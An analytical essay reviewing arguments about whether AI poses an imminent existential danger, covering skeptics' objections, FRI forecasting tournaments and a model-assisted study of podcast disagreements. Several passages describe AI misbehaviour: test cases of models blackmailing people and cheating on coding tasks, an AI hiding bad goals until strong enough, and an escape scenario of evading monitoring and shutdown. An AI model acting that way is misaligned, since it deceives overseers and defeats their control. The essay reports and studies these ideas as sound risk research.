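Some skeptics expect machines to become very intelligent but think even a superintelligent AI would have no motive to attack or take over. They argue that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that the people who design AI have every incentive to make it obedient and hardly any to make it seek power.

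Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who led AI research at Meta for years, is the best-known proponent of this view. Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument from his appearance on Fridman's podcast.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reply, instrumental convergence. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gain resources, so it could resist its makers without the pride or aggression that evolution gave primates. LeCun's point about evolution doesn't answer this, but his point about incentives partly does, since companies will try to build systems that accept correction.

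LeCun's reassurance also applies only to a kind of AI that he hopes people will build. In the podcast reconstruction, he says that engineers can build explicit rules such as "obey humans" into what he calls objective-driven systems, but that large language models can't be controlled this way. Someone worried about AI that grows out of language models could quote him in support.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, defend a version that does apply to language models. They are answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has become the best-known argument that AI would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but also left them with a love of ice cream. They argue that nobody could have predicted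 that result, and that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has power.

Barnett and colleagues think the comparison between evolution and AI training fails. Evolution could shape the brain only through genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, where the results are fairly predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

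This is a good objection to the evolution analogy, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI lacks human drives. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behavior is "distinctly human, not alien". If so, language models have learned some human vices from human writing, and a liking for power could be among them. Barnett and colleagues note that such behavior is rare, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AI that is morally similar to humans. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader had reposted the essay, replied that a superintelligent human would be dangerous too.

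### Problems appear while people can still fix them

A skeptic who grants that AI may acquire bad goals can still expect engineers to catch them in time:

1. AI becomes more capable in small steps.
2. At each step, people notice what goes wrong and correct it before the next.
3. Corrections that work on weaker systems mostly go on working on stronger ones.
4. Therefore people will keep control.

LeCun expects AI to become as smart as a cat before it becomes as smart as a person, with engineers adding safeguards along the way. He compares this to jet engines, which became safe through decades of refinement rather than a general theory of safety. Barnett and colleagues say OpenAI's language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and patched them. They also ask why anyone should expect a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable.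 They observe that Microsoft would be difficult to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend time at a similar level of power.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time "before" an AI is able to kill everyone from the time "after", and think that safety methods tested before must work the first time after. Barnett and colleagues treat this as a claim about how fast AI improves. But the third premise can fail even if progress is slow. A system with bad goals that is too weak to win has a reason to behave well until it is stronger, so engineers might never see the problem they need to fix. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is evidence that corrections carry over from one generation to the next, but it comes entirely from systems that could not have overpowered anyone.

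The second premise depends on what people do as well as what they notice. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) describes several "checkpoints" that humanity would have to pass before AI could cause extinction. For example, AI would need people until machines ran the mines, chip factories and power stations, and people would see that coming. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that seeing it would be enough. Experts would have to agree that a system was dangerous, and competing companies would then have to stop. In 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause for six months, and none did. Swoboda and colleagues are even more doubtful about checkpoints after superintelligence exists, because it could foresee an attempt to switch it off and could copy itself elsewhere.

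The evidence from late 2026 weakens this argument more than it weakens the one about motives. If AI improves twice as fast, engineers have half as long to study each generation before a stronger one replaces it. They may get some of that time back if AI speeds up safety research equally.

Even slow change might not be safe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over work, culture and government bit by bit until institutions no longer serve people and nobody can reverse it. He finds these scenarios implausible as they stand because they assume that people would hardly resist. He expects protest, political conflict and sudden changes of direction. This is a reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but families would not obviously be safer in a society in violent conflict over AI.

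### Institutions slow everything down

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed treating AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. They restated the view with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. They argue that AI changes society only as people and organizations change how they work, which happens slowly because of regulation, professional habits and politics. So they expect AI's effects to arrive much more slowly than its capabilities. In medicine, for instance, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years.

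Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative, take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, and do not conclude that it is safe. They want society to become better at withstanding whatever goes wrong, which they consider the most neglected defense. They dispute the idea that superintelligence would easily overcome every obstacle. Williams, who sympathizes with them, thinks arguments of this kind show at most that people who expect superintelligence soon are wrong about its speed and scale, and that these people could still be right about the direction AI is taking.

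The argument only partly answers the imminent-danger claim, because institutions slow down only people who need their permission. A drug company has to wait for a trial to finish, but someone releasing a virus does not, and neither does an AI that breaks into computers. Swoboda and colleagues expect a superintelligence to get past safeguards by hacking and manipulation. A slow-moving hospital or ministry might even take longer to repair its defenses. The argument is strongest against predictions that AI will transform the economy within a few years, and against takeover plans that require AI to build factories and power stations first.

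### Nobody has explained how everyone would die

Marcus's reply to Coxon is mostly about a later step in the argument. He says that even if machines want to take over, are superintelligent, and cannot be unplugged, it does not follow that every human being dies. The concerned need to explain how that would happen, and Marcus has never seen an explanation that he considers sophisticated. He thinks the best attempt is the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, but he finds the relevant part weak and adds that they seem to know nothing about how war works.

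One reply is that a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. The analogy supports the claim that a superintelligence would win, but not that it would hunt down every survivor, which depends on its motives and means. Richards and colleagues argue that as long as AI needs people to run power stations and make chips, a superintelligence would recognize this and want to keep them alive. That protection would last only as long as the need did, and an AI might need far fewer than eight billion people.

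Marcus's objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that AI will cause extinction by 2030 than against the claim that the listener's family is in danger. Koçak and colleagues found a podcast guest who argued that AI could not wipe out the species, because if civilization collapsed, the machines would stop working and some humans would survive. That argument still allows for a collapse that could harm the listener's family.

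### The case for doom cannot be tested

Barnett and colleagues argue more generally that a theory about what training does to AI should make predictions people can check on existing systems. They say Yudkowsky and Soares make definite predictions only about future superintelligence, and support them with parables and analogies. When today's chatbots behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares say this reveals little, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues conclude that nothing anyone observes now could count much against the theory, so nobody should be nearly certain of it.

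Suppose a chatbot with good goals has a 99% chance of showing no malice in years of everyday use, and one with bad goals has a 90% chance because its training rewarded it for acting friendly. Years of friendly behavior then multiply the odds that a chatbot's goals are good by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If the odds started out even, the probability of good goals rises only from 50% to about 52%. On these figures, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that friendliness is weak evidence of good goals.

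But then the answer depends nearly entirely on the starting odds. Barnett and colleagues compare the AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. A poisoner might do the same, but people still eat the cookies because poisoners are rare. Barnett and colleagues think hidden malice in AI is similarly implausible without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think most goals that could make an AI enjoy acting friendly would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard enough. The two sides mainly disagree about how common bad goals are among AI systems that seem friendly, and friendly conversation alone isn't enough evidence to settle that.

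Part of the theory that AI will cause human extinction can be tested. The investor Marc Andreessen also told Fridman that arguments for extinction have no testable content, and Koçak and colleagues compare this claim with Yudkowsky's interview on the same podcast. Yudkowsky described an AI that finds security flaws, gets out onto the internet, hides its escape, and improves itself on unmonitored computers. Researchers can test whether a system can find flaws or deceive its operators, but they cannot safely test the last step, in which it kills everyone. A commenter on the reposted essay argued that some dangerous behavior may appear only in very capable systems, so demanding examples in advance misses the point.

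The complaint is aimed at people who think extinction is nearly certain, so it has less force against Hubinger's much weaker claim that the chance is more than 10%. Poor evidence about future superintelligence is also a reason for uncertainty in both directions. Nobody has tested the claim that people will be able to control it either, and Barnett and colleagues support that claim partly with their own analogies to cars, planes and genetically enhanced humans. Many skeptics decide against the danger because of a general presumption that extraordinary disasters are rare.

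### Present harms matter more

Richards and colleagues also argue that extinction by rogue AI should not be a global priority, although they think some research on it is worthwhile. Governments and researchers have limited money and attention, and surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions are already hurting people, while extinction is very unlikely. They compare prioritizing such an unlikely risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. By the same reasoning, any tiny chance of extinction would outweigh every other problem, but people don't act on that reasoning. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, for example.

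The comparison works only if the chance of extinction is tiny, such as one in a million. It fails at 5%, the median estimate among researchers AI Impacts surveyed, since people routinely insure against much less likely disasters. The argument therefore can't show that extinction is unlikely, because that is one of its premises.

Richards and colleagues offer some support for the premise. They argue that if AI researchers really believed in the danger, they would want to halt AI research or have governments control it like nuclear weapons, and that most researchers probably want neither. That was a reasonable guess in 2023. But in the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

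Talk of extinction might still crowd out work on other harms. Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause.) Marcus argues that warnings of doom bring AI companies more investment and so more power, whatever the people giving the warnings intend. Swoboda and colleagues think it more likely that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the worry. If Marcus is right, that is a reason to stop talking about the danger, but the danger could still be real.

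A related view is that people are the real danger. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about some humans using it "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Eight of Fridman's guests reasoned similarly. Like the fear of misuse in the Quinnipiac poll, this view is compatible with AI being an imminent danger. Some who hold it also say that reducing human carelessness and malice would make research on AI takeover unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues answer that finding out which human mistakes are dangerous may require studying how a takeover could happen.

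### Facts, forecasts, causes and values

The two sides make so many arguments that it is hard to tell what they mainly disagree about. Koçak and colleagues tried to measure this using the first 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two that were unavailable.

Language models did most of the analysis. Two of them, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the arguments into conclusions and supporting premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the results and decided on a final version. The models also supplied premises that a guest's argument needed but left unstated, and about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one of these. They sorted every premise into one of five types, listed in the table below.

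Koçak and colleagues' analysis of existential risk covered 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Matching every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gave 9,222 pairs, and they dropped 40 because both conclusions came from the same person. They used models to check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each remaining pair. The models classified 7,526 pairs, or 82%, as inconsistent. The models were then used to identify the premises that clashed and to separate "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the two speakers settled a root disagreement.

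| Type of premise | What it states | Share of root disagreements | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | What is or was the case | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | What a term means or covers | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The last column shows the share of root disagreements each type of premise would have if disagreements fell on premises at random. For factual claims that share is 38.6%, the same as their share of the premises in a typical pair, but they accounted for only half that. Causes and forecasts together accounted for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. So these guests disagreed mainly about what AI will do and why, and less often about present facts or about what would be good. They may still not have agreed on the facts, because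 two people who cite different facts may never contradict each other.

The 7,526 pairs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, because they come from fewer than 200 conclusions that the models reused many times. Koçak and colleagues adjusted their statistics for this reuse. After the adjustment, only the small difference for definitions could easily be due to chance.

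A more serious limit is that all the speakers were guests on one podcast, whose host likes to ask scientists and technologists how things work. The public may divide differently. In the Rethink Priorities survey, over a third of the people who rejected the extinction statement said other problems mattered more, which is largely a judgment about priorities.

The machine coding has been only partly checked. Two doctoral students examined 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with the models' own summaries of the interviews, and did not check the later judgments about which premises clashed or which disagreements were roots. The study also covers only what guests said. A guest who stresses a forecast in public may, like a survey respondent, have been persuaded by something else.

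One pair shows both what the method can do and where it needs a human reader. LeCun concluded that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, concluded that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run. He compared permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, or to the most complex software ever written running for a century without a single bug. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. The models traced their dispute to three roots:

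- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (a forecast)
- If some AI systems go rogue, can people use others to stop them? (a causal claim)
- Does the long history of countermeasures to new technology apply to a disaster that allows no second chance? (which the models classed as a fact)

According to the models' analysis, the two men also disagree on four other points, including whether engineers can guarantee that an AI will obey and whether better AI is automatically safer, but all four disagreements would disappear if the men agreed on the forecast.

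The second and third roots may be the same. In both, LeCun's premise conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that an existential disaster gives nobody a chance to learn from it. The two men are also partly answering different questions. LeCun says the risk is manageable, while Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee safety forever. These claims could both be true, just as airlines manage the risk of a crash without guaranteeing that there will never be one.

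But if a single failure would be final, even a small yearly risk adds up. A 0.1% chance each year comes to about 10% over a century, but only 0.3% over the next three years. So a person could agree with Yampolskiy that humanity will probably lose control of AI eventually, and still reject the claim that AI is an imminent danger to their family.

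## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

The podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues compared were talking to an interviewer, not to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has put people who disagree about AI into long debates and asked them for probabilities before and after. Its research director explains the purpose in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He says people who debate these risks rely on forecasts all the time but rarely state them.

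### The 2022 tournament

FRI's first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters and describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Finally, FRI merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated again before everyone submitted new forecasts. FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted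 what other participants would forecast.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither group was clearly predicting imminent danger. Spread evenly over 78 years, the experts' 12% comes to about 0.5% in any three years, and the superforecasters' 2.13% to less than 0.1%.

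The two groups also disagreed about other threats, though least about nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from different views of how dangerous the world is in general.

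Four months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them soon. They also point out that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

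The pattern in the forecasts fits this explanation, but it also fits honest disagreement. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people should agree with everyone else about the next two years and disagree about the next eighty. The lack of feedback also protects skeptics, since nobody can show in 2030 that a forecast of 0.38% for 2100 was wrong.

Participants who commented on FRI's announcement gave more ordinary explanations. One had been on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Another doubted that comment threads suited such a complex subject and had wanted video calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Also, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so fewer experts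 remained to make their case in the later rounds.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts' paper on its survey of researchers, cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two question formats, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. The lower estimates came from the format that showed people example odds of rare events. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had already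 formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But the two groups' medians for extinction, 0.38% and 3%, are less than one order of magnitude apart, so even a small fraction of that effect could matter.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned people

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk. FRI therefore ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

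Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 skeptics from people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained themselves well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. To find 11 concerned people, the researchers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. They wanted people who would probably put the risk above 10% and could argue clearly for that view.

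The size of the gap between the groups therefore results from how the participants were selected. The concerned group's median is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe, and the skeptics' median is weak evidence of what superforecasters in general believe. The study can test whether a gap like this persists after long and careful discussion. Open Philanthropy's role is a reason to check how the researchers framed the questions and chose the participants. But the discussion didn't win over the skeptics, even if the foundation hoped it would.

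The skeptics started by reading essays that argue for taking AI risk seriously. The participants then debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

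The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this strictly, as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to AI after GPT-4 came out, not to anything the skeptics had said. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them (a sixth increase only corrected a typo). At the end, the groups' medians were far apart, but the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4%.

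An AI takeover that left most people alive would not meet the study's definition of catastrophe. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes that AI might cause. The institute replied that it had tried a broader definition but could not write clear enough rules for deciding whether such a catastrophe had happened.

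The study also asked a question more relevant to a family, which was whether AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic put the probability at 1%, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%. If the deaths fell at random, a person alive at the time would have at least a 0.6% chance of dying this way by the skeptics' estimate and at least a 19% chance by the concerned group's estimate.

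Some of the skeptics objected to their label. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die than to a 25% chance. These people reject the claim that the danger is imminent, but they think the risk is too large to ignore.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the groups did not understand each other's arguments or had not spent enough time on them. There is moderately strong evidence against this. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. The concerned group knew that skeptics thought extinction required many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for danger rested on theory.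 The skeptics knew that the concerned group thought AI was improving quickly, that nobody could yet reliably give AI the right goals, and that companies had reasons to be careless.

A commenter noticed that the skeptics' summaries left out an argument from a member of the concerned group, that survival also requires many things to go right. The omission matters because the skeptics may be multiplying the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while the concerned group multiplies those of the steps to survival. Five steps at 80% each multiply to 33% in either case, so a person's estimate depends heavily on which outcome they treat as the default.

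Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper understanding of an argument than the ability to summarize it. But these skeptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the case, so it is hard to argue that they had never heard it.

Opponents in other fields don't always converge either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) asked 29 scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had designed studies together to test their competing predictions, whereas the people debating AI couldn't produce new evidence about 2100.

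### How to score a crux

The next possible explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should be able to name near-term events that would narrow their disagreement. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 of these possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

A good crux has to be reasonably likely to happen and has to change someone's estimate a lot. The researchers illustrate this with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The two results, weighted by how likely they are, average out to the original figure:

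0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

A consistent forecaster's current probability must equal the average probability they expect to hold after hearing the news. For example, someone who expects that average to be 22% should already be at 22%.

The score measures how much of the person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. It equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of yes, so it is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when the person is certain. At 25%, entropy is 0.81. It drops to 0.34 if the crux happens and rises to 0.88 if it doesn't, for a weighted average of 0.77. Learning the answer would remove about 5% of this person's uncertainty, while learning whether the catastrophe happens would remove all of it. The median score for each participant's own best crux was 5.3% among the concerned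 and 9.5% among the skeptics.

The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. For comparison, the starting medians for the risk by 2100 were 0.10% and 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
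| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves novel math problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year or more | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |

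Many popular topics turned out to matter little to how people judged the risk from AI. Neither faster economic growth nor a law requiring companies to test AI before releasing it would have changed the median person's estimate in either group. The skeptics thought AI was more likely to solve novel math problems than the concerned group did, but they expected to be hardly any more worried if it did.

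Among questions due by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. These people were superforecasters for the skeptics and five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, for the concerned participants. If three of the five researchers halved their estimates, the concerned participants' median estimate would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change theirs. One of these skeptics reasoned that if the researchers' arguments did not convince him now, he probably shouldn't follow them when they changed their minds.

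It is sensible to defer to people whose reasoning one trusts, because they may have learned something, but this makes it harder for the groups to agree. News that persuades one side's authorities may not matter to the other side. Nothing in Christiano's 2026 warnings suggests that he, at least, is about to halve his estimate.

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The crux in the first row of the table did the most to bring the sides together. It was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory.

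Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, starts at 0.2%, and Yael, who is concerned, starts at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Blake gives the event a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which the researchers combine into about 22%.

- If it happens, Blake rises to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. The gap grows to about 30.3 points.
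- If it doesn't happen, Blake barely moves and Yael falls to 19.4%. The gap shrinks to 19.2 points.

Weighting these two gaps by 22% and 78% gives an average of about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. The researchers report a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either measure, about 95% of the disagreement would remain. Most of the convergence would come from Yael becoming less worried if nothing happens.

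The number is so small partly because the skeptics start so low. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The number is also small because other things can happen in the seventy years after 2030.

People may also interpret the same event differently. If evaluators reported that an AI had evaded shutdown, someone who expects dangerous AI might imagine it defying a government, while a skeptic might assume it had met the criteria only on a technicality. Even within the concerned group, some would be more worried because dangerous AI had come sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it.

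The 5% applies to one question at a time. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened together, which could have a much larger effect. They also say that better cruxes may exist. The result is good evidence that no single question in their set divides the two sides, but weaker evidence that events before 2030 can't bring them together.

### Near agreement over a thousand years

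The groups were much closer on the distant future, which supports a third explanation, that they expect similar things on very different dates. Skeptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI able to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks would exist by 2100. The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from misuse of AI or from AI acting against human interests, including extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

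| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each is a separate median.)

The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. Three of the 11 skeptics said this would never happen. Some participants did not think displacement would be bad, because people might willingly leave decisions to AI that served them well.

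The skeptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100 but did not expect displacement for another 350 years, and they gave several reasons for the gap. The last few percent of tasks might include important ones that still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and an AI without them would struggle to control anything physical. People might also build powerful AI but decide not to use it widely. The median skeptic gave this outcome about a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

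The Wharton School's profile of one of the researchers, *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, summarizes the journal version published in 2025. It covers two such studies and reports the same pattern, with both groups putting the risk of extremely bad outcomes at 30% to 40% when asked about the year 2500 and beyond.

The near agreement depends on combining extinction with much milder outcomes, such as a world where people are miserable. A skeptic and a concerned person who both say 30% may therefore be thinking of different outcomes. The groups remained far apart on extinction before 2100. The median skeptic gave AI a 0.02% chance of intentionally causing it, while the median concerned participant gave it a 12% chance.

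The dates matter more than the totals for the claim that AI is an imminent danger. Even the concerned group's median date for displacement was 22 years away at the time, so most of them were not predicting that AI would take over within a few years. The study was about whether AI is an existential risk this century, and a member of either group could have told a worried parent in 2023 that the next few years would probably be safe.

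### Slow change and long arguments

The last explanation is that the groups disagree about more than AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a sudden end to humanity was unlikely. The concerned tended to start from the example of humans, a more intelligent species that spread across the continents as many large mammals died out.

The two sides reason from different precedents. Those who see AI as another technology can point to many inventions that people learned to control, while those who see it as more like a new species have fewer precedents, with worse outcomes. The species comparison is loose because humans design AI, whereas mammoths did not design humans. The technology comparison is also loose if AI comes to pursue goals of its own.

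The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned gave them weight, while the skeptics doubted that they were useful for forecasting and wanted demonstrations. This helps explain why the question about evaluators did best. A positive answer would give skeptics an observed case of self-preserving AI instead of a theory.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One thought the concerned might rely on long arguments only because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs an argument for it, while someone who expects no break can point to the record. Another replied that this explains why the concerned argue as they do, but doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable. A third asked whether the concerned also trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them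 only on AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. FRI can't answer this question from its 2023 data but would like to study it.

Personality might explain some of the difference. The skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and early reviewers suggested that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences. The participants did not take a personality test, so this is a guess.

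### Who was right by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

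| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. All four failures stem from language models improving faster than expected, so they are not independent. Still, they are evidence against the assumption that AI would change slowly.

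By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They expected more progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Perhaps people who study a technology tend to expect a lot from it, which happened to help in AI.

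Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI says the formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities.

Accuracy was also unrelated to views on long-term risk. When FRI divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the better forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about 2100. The check therefore gives no general reason to side with the optimists or the pessimists.

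The tournament weakens one common argument for the skeptics, that superforecasters have earned more trust than experts. Superforecasters built their reputation mainly on questions about world affairs that resolve within two years. In one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. In this tournament, they did no better than experts overall and worse on AI. But the experts' advantage was in predicting what AI could do, and someone who predicts benchmark results correctly can still be wrong about whether AI will escape control or kill anyone.

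The superforecasters' mistake should still change when they expect a bad outcome. The skeptics of 2023 gave a 7.6% chance of one before 2100 and a 12% chance of one in the following century. If AI develops so fast that everything they expected by 2200 happens by 2100, and they change nothing else, their figure for this century rises to about 20%. This calculation is crude because some of their reasons for expecting delay had nothing to do with how fast software improves. But it shows how someone could keep their whole view of what AI will eventually do and still have to become much more worried about the near future.

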